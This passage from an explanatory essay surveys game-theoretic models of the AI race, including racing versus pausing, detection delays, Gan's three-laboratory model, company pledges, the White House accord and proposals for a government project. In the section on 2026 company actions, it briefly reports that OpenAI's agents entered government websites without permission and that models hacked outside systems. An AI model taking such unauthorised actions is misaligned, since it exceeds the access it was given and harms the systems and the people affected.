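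Both players would gain by waiting, since even the loser of the later race ends up slightly better off than the winner of the early one. But if each expects the other to deploy in a year, each wants to deploy a day sooner. The same reasoning then applies to the new date, so the planned date keeps moving earlier until being first is no longer worth the investment.

If a player thinks it is more careful than its rival, the ruin comes back into the comparison and makes matters worse by adding to the player's incentive to lead. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of alignment. If the rival's AI had only a 60 percent chance of being aligned, the expected loss from following would be 200 rather than 100, and the advantage of leading would rise from 70 to 170. Tan spends little time on the reverse case, in which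 a player believes its rival is more careful. That player would have a reason to let the rival go first, and a larger D would strengthen it.

Both papers let a catastrophe hit both sides, but they differ over what a player can change by holding back. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that pauses makes its own AI safe, and if both pause there is no danger. In Tan's comparison, when a player holds back, the rival still deploys an equally dangerous system. Tan says the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is a given. This is premise 1 of the argument for racing, that somebody will build advanced AI soon whoever abstains, written as an equation. Under that premise, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the comparison between racing and holding back.

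Tan also assumes that the follower gets almost none of the prize. If the two players shared it equally, neither would have a reason to hurry. He suggests making developers post collateral that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate, because only the leader would bear that cost. To remove the suicide region completely, the collateral would have to be twice the cost of global ruin, which he admits nobody could pay. A smaller sum would still discourage some deployments.

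Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, since the reward for winning would be unchanged. The calls for slower development after the July attack are some evidence against this, though most of them were conditional. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar trap among companies, which race for AGI even though they expect to end up worse off once the market is large enough.

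### A race in which each side can answer the other

A real race lasts for years, and both sides can change speed during it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that choose how fast to advance at every moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate g, which is slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger as long as the most capable model stays within what safety research can handle. Once it moves beyond that, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the US and China.

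The outcome depends on three rates: the yearly chance of disaster from going too fast; α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits; and β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In this example, α is 40 percent a year, β is 20 percent a year, and the safe pace is half of full speed. If the danger is the same at any speed above the safe pace, the results are as follows.

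- Below a danger of 10 percent a year, the firms race. Racing together raises their profits by an extra 10 percentage points a year compared with going at the safe pace together, so the added growth outweighs the risk.
- Between 10 and 20 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms would rather pace together, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race as well.
- Above 20 percent, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Even against a rival that never slows down, a firm gains by holding back for a while, because the danger outweighs the 20 points of profit growth that it gives up.

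In general, the thresholds are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If safety research moved at three-quarters of full speed rather than half, the firms would give up less growth by keeping to the safe pace, and the thresholds would fall to 5 and 10 percent. Better safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain as well as making AI safer, and the break-even formula omits the first effect.

In the middle range, a small difference in payoff can be enough to keep a race going. In one example, both firms would do better by pacing. But a leader that slows down until a racing rival catches up, and then races again, gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. That loss of about 1.5 percent is enough for a profit-seeking firm to reject restraint.

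Cooperation in this model also requires a firm that is ahead to hold back while the other races to catch up. Both settle at the safe pace only after they are level. Many supporters of an American lead would hate this, and a government willing to slow down only if it stayed in front could not follow the strategy. The leader may also refuse if safety research is too far behind, because it would have to wait too long.

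### Does it help to see what the rival is doing?

For Armstrong and colleagues, information about rivals is mostly a hazard, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it makes restraint easier. Teams in the Armstrong model choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a close rival only to cut corners. Because the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* choose repeatedly, they can check that the other side is still holding back and speed up if it isn't. The threat of a renewed race makes cheating unattractive.

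Hidden progress weakens that threat. A company can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside learns of it, and if it secretly races during that time, it keeps the lead it builds after its rival finds out. The formula in the paper gives the longest detection delay that pacing can survive. With the growth rates above, and firms that discount future profits by 25 percent a year, the limit is about four years when the danger is 15 percent a year, 17 months at 12 percent, and eight months at 11 percent. The exact figures depend on invented inputs, but it is plausible that the less danger the two sides see, the sooner each must be able to catch the other cheating. The authors suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

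At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked if he would support a pause that every competitor joined, and said "I think so." Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world but doubted that anyone could enforce it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why firms that would prefer a joint pause might still fail to stop. In an earlier paper, they consider firms that can't restart once they have stopped.

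If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop, though possibly late. In one example, firms whose market shares don't depend on who has the better AI stop when the rate of danger reaches 0.3. If a better AI wins customers from the rival, they may continue until the rate reaches 0.8. If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped would fall behind while its rival, unaware, kept going.

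Trust matters as well as information. If firms think it likely enough that their rival is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are in fact reasonable. If they think it unlikely enough, two reasonable firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, both outcomes are possible, and faster detection can temporarily make things worse. Each firm then loses less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, so each would prefer to stop second.

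Tan also warns that reliable monitoring can become dangerous near the end of the race. While neither side is close to AGI, monitoring calms both, because each can see that it has time. But if it shows that one side is about to succeed, the other may deploy an unsafe system at once rather than lose everything. Monitoring is therefore most useful if the two sides have agreed beforehand what to do when one gets close, for instance to share the prize.

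### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Much of this disagreement fits into a two-by-two table of each side's choice to race or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side does best by matching the other, holding back if the other holds back and racing if the other races. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag.

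The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how one becomes the other. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides score 0. If one side builds it, or if both try and one gets there first, the AI is either aligned, which is good for the winner and bad for the loser, or misaligned, which is a disaster for both. Two equal sides that both build have an even chance of winning. Suppose that winning scores 10, losing scores −10 and disaster scores −90. These are one side's expected scores if it believes that the chance of disaster is 5 percent:

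| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −14 |
| Build | 5 | −4.5 |

Building is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the same side believes that the chance of disaster is 20 percent, the scores change:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −26 |
| Build | −10 | −18 |

Now it should hold back if the rival does, because the belief about accidents has changed. The technology, the rival and the value of winning are the same as before.

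The switch comes where building alone stops being better than the status quo. If disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, this happens at a risk of 1/(1 + k), which is 10 percent when k is 9, as in the tables, and 1 percent when k is 99. This point doesn't depend on how much a side fears losing, so hatred of a rival does not by itself make cooperation irrational. A reader of the essay objected that leaders might value winning far more than it assumes, since superintelligence could save them from ageing and death. That would lower k and raise the risk at which restraint makes sense.

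The more a side fears losing, the more it must trust its rival to hold back before it should do so itself. At a 20 percent risk, a side should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. At a 12 percent risk, that threshold is 81 percent. If losing scored −30 rather than −10, the threshold at a 20 percent risk would rise from 44 to 62 percent. Karl could therefore sign a treaty without being inconsistent, but he would need better evidence than Ruth that the other side was keeping it.

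Both sides also have to believe in the danger. If one government puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent, the sceptical one builds whatever the other does. The worried one can work this out, and its best reply is to build too, which scores −18 rather than −26. Cooperation in a stag hunt can thus collapse if one player thinks the game is a prisoner's dilemma, or if the other merely suspects that they do.

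Two other analyses find a similar turning point. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that one or the other of two countries will build AGI, and lets each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The countries accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. If the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risk to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

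Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who believe advanced AI would give its first builder a decisive advantage should already see the race as a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt). On that assumption, racing raises the risk of both great-power war and losing control of the AI, and winning could undermine democracy at home. States that put survival first should therefore prefer to stop together.

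This argument works only if the extra dangers also make racing alone unattractive. But war, for instance, might be likely only when both sides race. If the threat of war lowers the score for a mutual race from −4.5 to −20 in the table for a 5 percent risk, building is still better when the rival holds back, but holding back is now better when the rival builds. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side then wants to convince the other that it will never stop, which makes a treaty harder to reach.

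### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a small version of the race. They recruited 338 participants online and analysed their choices in 172 pairs. Each person played a company developing a new technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, for example 2.4 rather than 1 if the other player chose safe development. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

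A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all the points from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that players would be safer at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People often chose unsafe development even when the maximum was 90 percent. The rules may explain part of this. In a nine-round game against someone who is always safe, a single unsafe choice turns a tie into a win and carries a risk of only 10 percent, even in the most dangerous group. That choice would raise the expected score from 59 points to about 99.

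The other player's behavior did predict people's choices. In the fullest statistical model, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players chose safely, being one step further ahead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of an unsafe choice. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's opening move. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another.

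These patterns come from exploratory analysis done after the planned tests failed, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. They also don't prove that one player's choice caused the next, because both depend on earlier play. If the effect of the opponent's last move is confirmed, it matters for unilateral slowing, because people who copy recklessness may also copy caution. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players with different strategies and found that starting safely and then copying the opponent did best when the maximum risk was 90 percent. At 60 percent, it was better to start with an unsafe choice and then copy.

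A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), had leading language models play the same race and a version with more than two companies. The models adopted more extreme policies than people had and varied less, which makes them poor stand-ins for human decision-makers in this kind of research.

The biggest difference between the experiment and an AI race is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks, although a cautious player could still lose the prize. Misaligned AI could hurt both sides, and the models differ on how that affects a race. In Tan's model, it removes the reason to hold back, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it gives even a rival that cares only about profit a reason to slow down.

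## Does the argument hold between companies?

AI companies used the argument to justify racing one another before American politicians used it to justify racing China. Fear of a careless competitor helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk, in an email that a lawsuit later made public, that humanity would almost certainly develop AI regardless, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which they wanted to run more carefully. Two years later Musk, who by then distrusted both OpenAI and Google, started xAI.

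### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy would not give it enough influence. It also worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

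This promise follows from the founders' own reasoning. If a company races because a careless competitor might win, it has no reason to race against a careful one. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor was careful enough, and two companies equally close to building advanced AI could each wait for the other to stop.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as part of a structure that gave the company good incentives. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to keep publishing the Charter, according to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025). The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign about the restructuring, therefore lists the commitment as surviving.

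OpenAI has since given less prominence to the Charter's clause about stepping aside for a competitor. Altman issued new principles in April 2026 that do not mention stepping aside. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* compares them with the Charter. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said these principles guide its work. The clause remains on OpenAI's website, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing in December.

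### Can a careful leader pull the others up?

Amodei wants Anthropic to start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. He denies that the company exists to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. Competitors can adopt the techniques Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract good employees. Amodei asks people who join because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

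Amodei admits that although a company has more influence when it leads, its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still influence the others, though less strongly. The case for leading therefore depends on how much extra influence first place brings and how much it speeds up everyone else, and Amodei estimates neither.

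There is some evidence that companies follow a competitor's example. Anthropic committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI announced similar arrangements with four organisations in November. But OpenAI also had its own accidents to respond to, so Anthropic's example may have made little difference.

Critics suspect self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the law to require of others. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. OpenAI did delay its share sale, until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking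 at least $30 billion from private investors.

A rule that helps Anthropic could still make everyone safer, so the charge of self-interest does not show that the proposals are wrong. But the charge is a good reason for someone other than the companies to write the rules and check that the companies follow them.

### Gan's race between three laboratories

Gan's model shows how competition could make AI more dangerous even if every company were equally careful. Three identical laboratories each choose a fixed share of their compute to use for making AI more capable. They use another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. The model starts when AI automates coding and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main case, racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe,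 as in the AI Futures Project's worked example.

Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of ordinary safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. But delay also exposes the world to each generation of models for longer. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, during the second half of the climb in capability.

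The laboratories hurry for two reasons. The first is a commercial prize worth as much as everything else they own. Finishing a year earlier than a competitor multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating that competitor to the prize by 2.5. A laboratory a year ahead of both competitors has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level. The second reason is that each laboratory counts only its own loss from a catastrophe that would destroy all three, so it ignores two thirds of the harm its speed may do to the industry.

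Suppose the industry is deciding whether to wait one more month. Gan adds up the danger over time in points, where one point is a 1 percent risk in a single month. Waiting a month lowers the laboratories' expected value by 0.25 percent because they finish later. If they all wait together, no laboratory's chance of winning the prize changes, so the industry should wait whenever a month removes at least 0.25 points of danger.

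A laboratory that waits alone also falls behind its rivals and loses another 2.5 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent. It counts only a third of the danger it removes, so it will wait only if the month's delay reduces the danger by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 points. This is 33 times the industry's threshold.

In general, the threshold for a racing laboratory is

nd + h(n − 1)z,

where n is the number of laboratories, d is the monthly cost of finishing later, h is how sharply a month's head start raises the odds of winning, and z is the prize's share of the industry's value. Here n is 3, d is 0.25 percent, h is 7.5 percent and z is one half.

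The next table shows what happens when one or both forces disappear. The 37-month figure in the second row follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| How the pace is set | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger its research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
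| They choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan also reports a 4.1 percent chance of catastrophe under a common rule, but only if every laboratory puts a quarter of its compute into safety. Racing laboratories that did the same would still run a 53.6 percent risk, so the fair comparisons between racing and a common rule are 75 percent with 6 percent and 53.6 percent with 4.1 percent.

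The prize does more damage when laboratories ignore part of the danger their research adds. Removing the prize alone closes 63 of the 69 points between racing and a common rule, but it would close only 27 points if each laboratory already counted all of that danger. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm gives every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the harm.

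In Gan's model, adding laboratories makes the race faster. With two laboratories, each puts 11 percent of its compute into capability research and the risk is 53 percent. A third raises the risk to 75 percent, and a fourth to 81 percent. Someone who founds a third company to make AI safer would have to offset the 22 percentage points of risk that the company adds. All laboratories in the model are equally careful, so it doesn't show whether an unusually careful newcomer could do that.

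### What one laboratory can achieve alone

Gan also fixes one laboratory at a slower pace in the model and lets the other two respond. The last column below shows how far the slower laboratory's chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Slower laboratory's research share | Competitors' share | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all adopt its share | Its chance of the prize |
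|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | About 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | About 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | About 1% |

In each case, one laboratory that restrains itself achieves less than a third of what the same limit would achieve if applied to all three. The other two still produce most of the danger and slow down only a little. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each could gain by breaking it.

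But slowing down alone is still useful. By the paper's formulas, a laboratory that cut its research share to 10 percent would lose only about 2 percent of its expected payoff, because its better chance of survival would almost make up for its worse chance of winning the prize. The risk to everyone would fall from 75 to 68 percent. A company that gave even a little weight to people other than its owners should make that cut. With the much larger cut to 0.06 percent, it would lose about a fifth of its expected payoff.

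If one laboratory slows down slightly, its competitors also slow down when the prize is large compared with the rest of their value, and speed up when it is small. The main case is exactly on the boundary between these two responses.

Gan finds one way to remove both forces without limiting research. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and each would face the full danger its discoveries added. They would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. But real companies publish late and keep their most useful findings private. The model also leaves out the fact that full publication would give those findings to foreign competitors.

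### How far to trust the numbers

Gan assumes that companies put half their compute into capability research, then works out how strongly the contest must reward speed to explain that choice. The model therefore does not predict that companies will race, and the finding that the contest must strongly reward speed comes partly from this assumption.

The result also depends on the full-speed risk. If that risk is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a much smaller gain than in the main case. The prize then accounts for 44 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders of removal, compared with 65 percent in the main case. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, laboratories would race even without a contest. They would put more than half their compute into capability research just to finish sooner, because each ignores most of the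 danger.

The argument also depends on laboratories being able to use extra time to improve safety. If they learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to risk, and even a rule that applied to all of them would not slow them down.

The 69-month slowdown is the least realistic part. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so it would grow about 2,900-fold in that time. Without that growth, the laboratories could not finish while devoting only 0.06 percent of their compute to capability research. Investors might not pay for it if the models hardly improved. The rule that allows at most a year's delay is closer to what a government might try, and it still leaves a 47 percent risk.

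### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI did the most to slow its own research. In early August it slowed work on its coming Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyberattack abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Later that month it paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI attributed its caution to the July attack and the early evidence about Astra in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

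A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, came after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission. During that pause, the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Some headlines said OpenAI had scrapped the release.

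These decisions are better evidence of caution than an endorsement of slower AI development, because they delayed OpenAI relative to its competitors. But Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI also announced a range of products meant to make AI more independent the day after it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

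OpenAI does not want to rely on companies holding back alone, arguing that a company that does so can fall behind. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, it proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each agreed threshold. OpenAI has not proposed exact thresholds or settled how a company would pass them.

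Anthropic's main unilateral step was to give six employees of the non-profit METR access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent, because they lack the legal authority of bank supervisors and because someone who has a desk at Anthropic and earns a fifth of an employee's pay will eventually apply for a job there. Even independent evaluators would not slow research by themselves, but they could check whether a company was obeying a limit on the pace of its research, which would make it easier for competitors to accept one.

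The employees who signed the July letter could not bind their employers, so they appealed to the government instead.

The government's answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. In this document "super intelligence" simply means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Each company promised four layers of control:

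- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties and does not require the companies to publish the audits. David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

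The accord also doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model each company still has the same reason to race, and some of the benefit of better safety work is lost. If audits made safety research 25 percent more productive and the companies kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies would respond by speeding up, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. That reduction is still worth having, and audits could do more if the government later added a speed limit for the auditors to check.

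### A rival company is not a rival state

A government can inspect the data centres of every company in its territory, fine companies that break the rules, and stop their projects, so no company has to trust the others' promises. No court has that power over both the US and China. A law would also remove the risk that companies break antitrust rules by agreeing among themselves to slow down. Gan notes that even the accord's plan for regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

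The US government has the power to limit the speed of research but has chosen not to. Sacks says that companies can slow down if they want to. In Gan's model they can, but a company that slowed down on its own would leave most of the danger in place and give up much of its chance to lead.

Losing to a company may also be less harmful than losing to a state. If a careless American company built advanced AI first and kept control of it, the company would still have to obey American law, at least while the government could enforce it. Its success might be almost as good for the public as a competitor's. In the break-even formula, that would put v, the value of a rival's safe win, close to 1.

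With v at exactly 1, slowing is better when

p > qb / (q + r − qr).

As before, p is the risk from racing, q is the chance that slowing loses the lead, r is the share of the risk that slowing removes, and b is the chance that the rival causes a catastrophe if it leads. If the rival is as dangerous as the company itself (b = p), slowing lowers the public's risk unless it removes none of the risk from racing or is certain to lose the lead.

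Leading companies are often close together, so suppose that slowing down halves a company's risk of causing a catastrophe but gives it an 80 percent chance of losing the lead. Racing is then better for the public only if the competitor is over 12.5 percent more likely to cause a catastrophe than the company would be if it raced. If the chance of losing the lead is 50 percent, the competitor must be over 50 percent more likely to cause one.

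A company's public case for racing other companies therefore depends almost entirely on its claim to be safer than they are. There is little evidence that the leading companies differ much in safety. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind similar overall grades, and those grades don't measure how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe. A company might have a stronger case for racing xAI, which got a much lower grade, but only if xAI were in a position to take the lead.

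A competitor's safe win could also be worth much less if its owners used their AI to seize power. OpenAI defends competition partly because it helps prevent this concentration of power. A shared limit on the speed of AI development would preserve several competitors, whereas a race that gives the winner a decisive advantage might leave only one.

A national rule could settle the race between a country's own companies, but its government would still face a foreign rival. In Gan's model, the rule that allows a year's delay spreads 18 months of progress over 30 months. If half of China's progress comes from copying American work and American companies start six months ahead, China would catch up at about the end of the 30 months.

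## Would a single government project lower both risks?

A national limit on the speed of AI development would still leave a country with several laboratories, each with its own secrets to protect. Supporters of merging them into a government project expect this to end the race between domestic laboratories, improve security, and let one decision-maker use the country's lead over rivals for safety work. If they are right, a project would lower both the risk of catastrophe and the risk of losing to a rival.

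### Aschenbrenner's Project

The best-known version of the idea is in "The Project," chapter IV of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which presents it mainly as a forecast. Aschenbrenner had watched the US ignore Covid for weeks in early 2020, then suddenly shut down and spend trillions of dollars. He expected a similar reversal on AI after a frightening demonstration or after Chinese spies were discovered in the labs. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028, a few hundred researchers would be building AGI at a secure site.

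Aschenbrenner thought the laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. They might deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing does, so their researchers would not necessarily work for the government. Close allies would pool their resources with America's, as Britain did for the atomic bomb under the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943. Companies could develop civilian uses after the most dangerous period.

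Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could keep up with AI that was rapidly improving itself. In one scenario, the latest system shows ambiguous warning signs and safety staff want to delay the next training run by three months, but intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He wants a clear chain of command for such decisions, because competing companies would first have to persuade one another to wait. He isn't confident that a government would decide well, but he expects start-ups to do worse.

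### What the Commission asked for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI its first recommendation. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. They defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

The Commission asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which would require suppliers to fill orders for it before almost all others. Neither measure concerned safety or required the laboratories to merge. Several companies could have taken the contracts and kept racing each other with public money, so the plan might have sped up the domestic race instead of ending it.

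### What Washington has done instead

By early December 2026, the US government had gained more control over who could use the best models, but it had not taken over their training. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, was a programme to apply AI to science using federal data and supercomputers. Although the order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, it left the companies in charge of their own models.

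The government intervened more directly in June 2026. An executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government had not published the framework by October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was also deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

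Trump has also considered having the government own part of the AI industry. In June he said that a "partnership" with the public would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). But a government that owned shares would not necessarily decide when a company trained a model. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That month Trump praised the White House accord for its "tremendous self-policing", Basu reports.

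Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* that in November the administration was planning to name more than two dozen "national champions" and help them sell abroad. That policy supports many competitors and doesn't suggest that the government intends to merge them. Official references to "Super Intelligence" aren't evidence of a single government project either, because Trump has ordered the government to use that term for all AI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

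Some people on the left now want the state to take over AI companies for reasons unrelated to beating China. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls for expropriating the companies, which he considers dangerous and increasingly embedded in the security state. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) answers that every major technological revolution prompts calls for central control.

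A government could still change course quickly. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a 2025 workshop with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. They estimated the chance that a government project would build the first AI that makes AI research ten times as fast, assuming that someone builds it in the US by 2035. A project counted only if the government decided when to start and stop training and also acquired the finished model. The median estimates averaged 34 percent.

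| Form of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government leads a group of laboratories | 14% |
| Government hires one contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory builds the AI | 4% |
| Government nationalises a company during development | 4% |
| Government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |

The participants were very unsure, with an average 90 percent interval from 11 to 61 percent, and three hours of discussion barely changed their minds. They had also looked at 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects among them but only 23 percent of the advances in AI, so the forecast depends on whether advanced AI will be more like the megaprojects or the earlier AI advances. The present licensing system would not count as a project, because the companies still decide when to train and keep the models.

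### Would one project go more slowly?

In Gan's model of competing laboratories, a laboratory with no competitors would choose the same pace as under a common rule. A merger that left no rivals at all would therefore cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent.

But a merger of American laboratories would still leave China as a competitor. If China counts as a fourth laboratory, merging the three American ones cuts the number of competitors from four to two and the risk in Gan's model from 81 to 53 percent. These figures are only a rough guide, because the laboratories in Gan's model are all equal. A merged American project would have far more compute than a Chinese one, and could use this advantage either to slow down safely or to go faster.

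The project's pace would also depend on the goals of whoever controlled it. By Gan's formula, each of two competitors in the main case would wait a month only if the delay reduced the danger by at least 4.25 points. If both cared only about winning, the threshold would be 8 points, almost the same as for three companies racing for profit. A president who cared only about beating China could therefore recreate much of the pressure that the merger had removed.

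Merging AI efforts into a single government project would make a pause easier to order, but its leader would still have to want one. A leader with Trump's views would probably use the pooled chips to develop AI faster.

### Better security, less scrutiny

Critics of a single government project find the security argument for it hardest to dismiss. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence. He wants extreme vetting, constant monitoring, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and government protection for data centres.

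Even these measures might fail, since Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman add that harsh security could drive away talented researchers, and that putting everything in one place would make it easier to destroy in a single attack. In a 2024 essay on whether there should be just one Western project, Forethought finds the overall effect on security unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend but might provoke a larger effort to steal from it. Even without a single project, the government could help several companies protect themselves.

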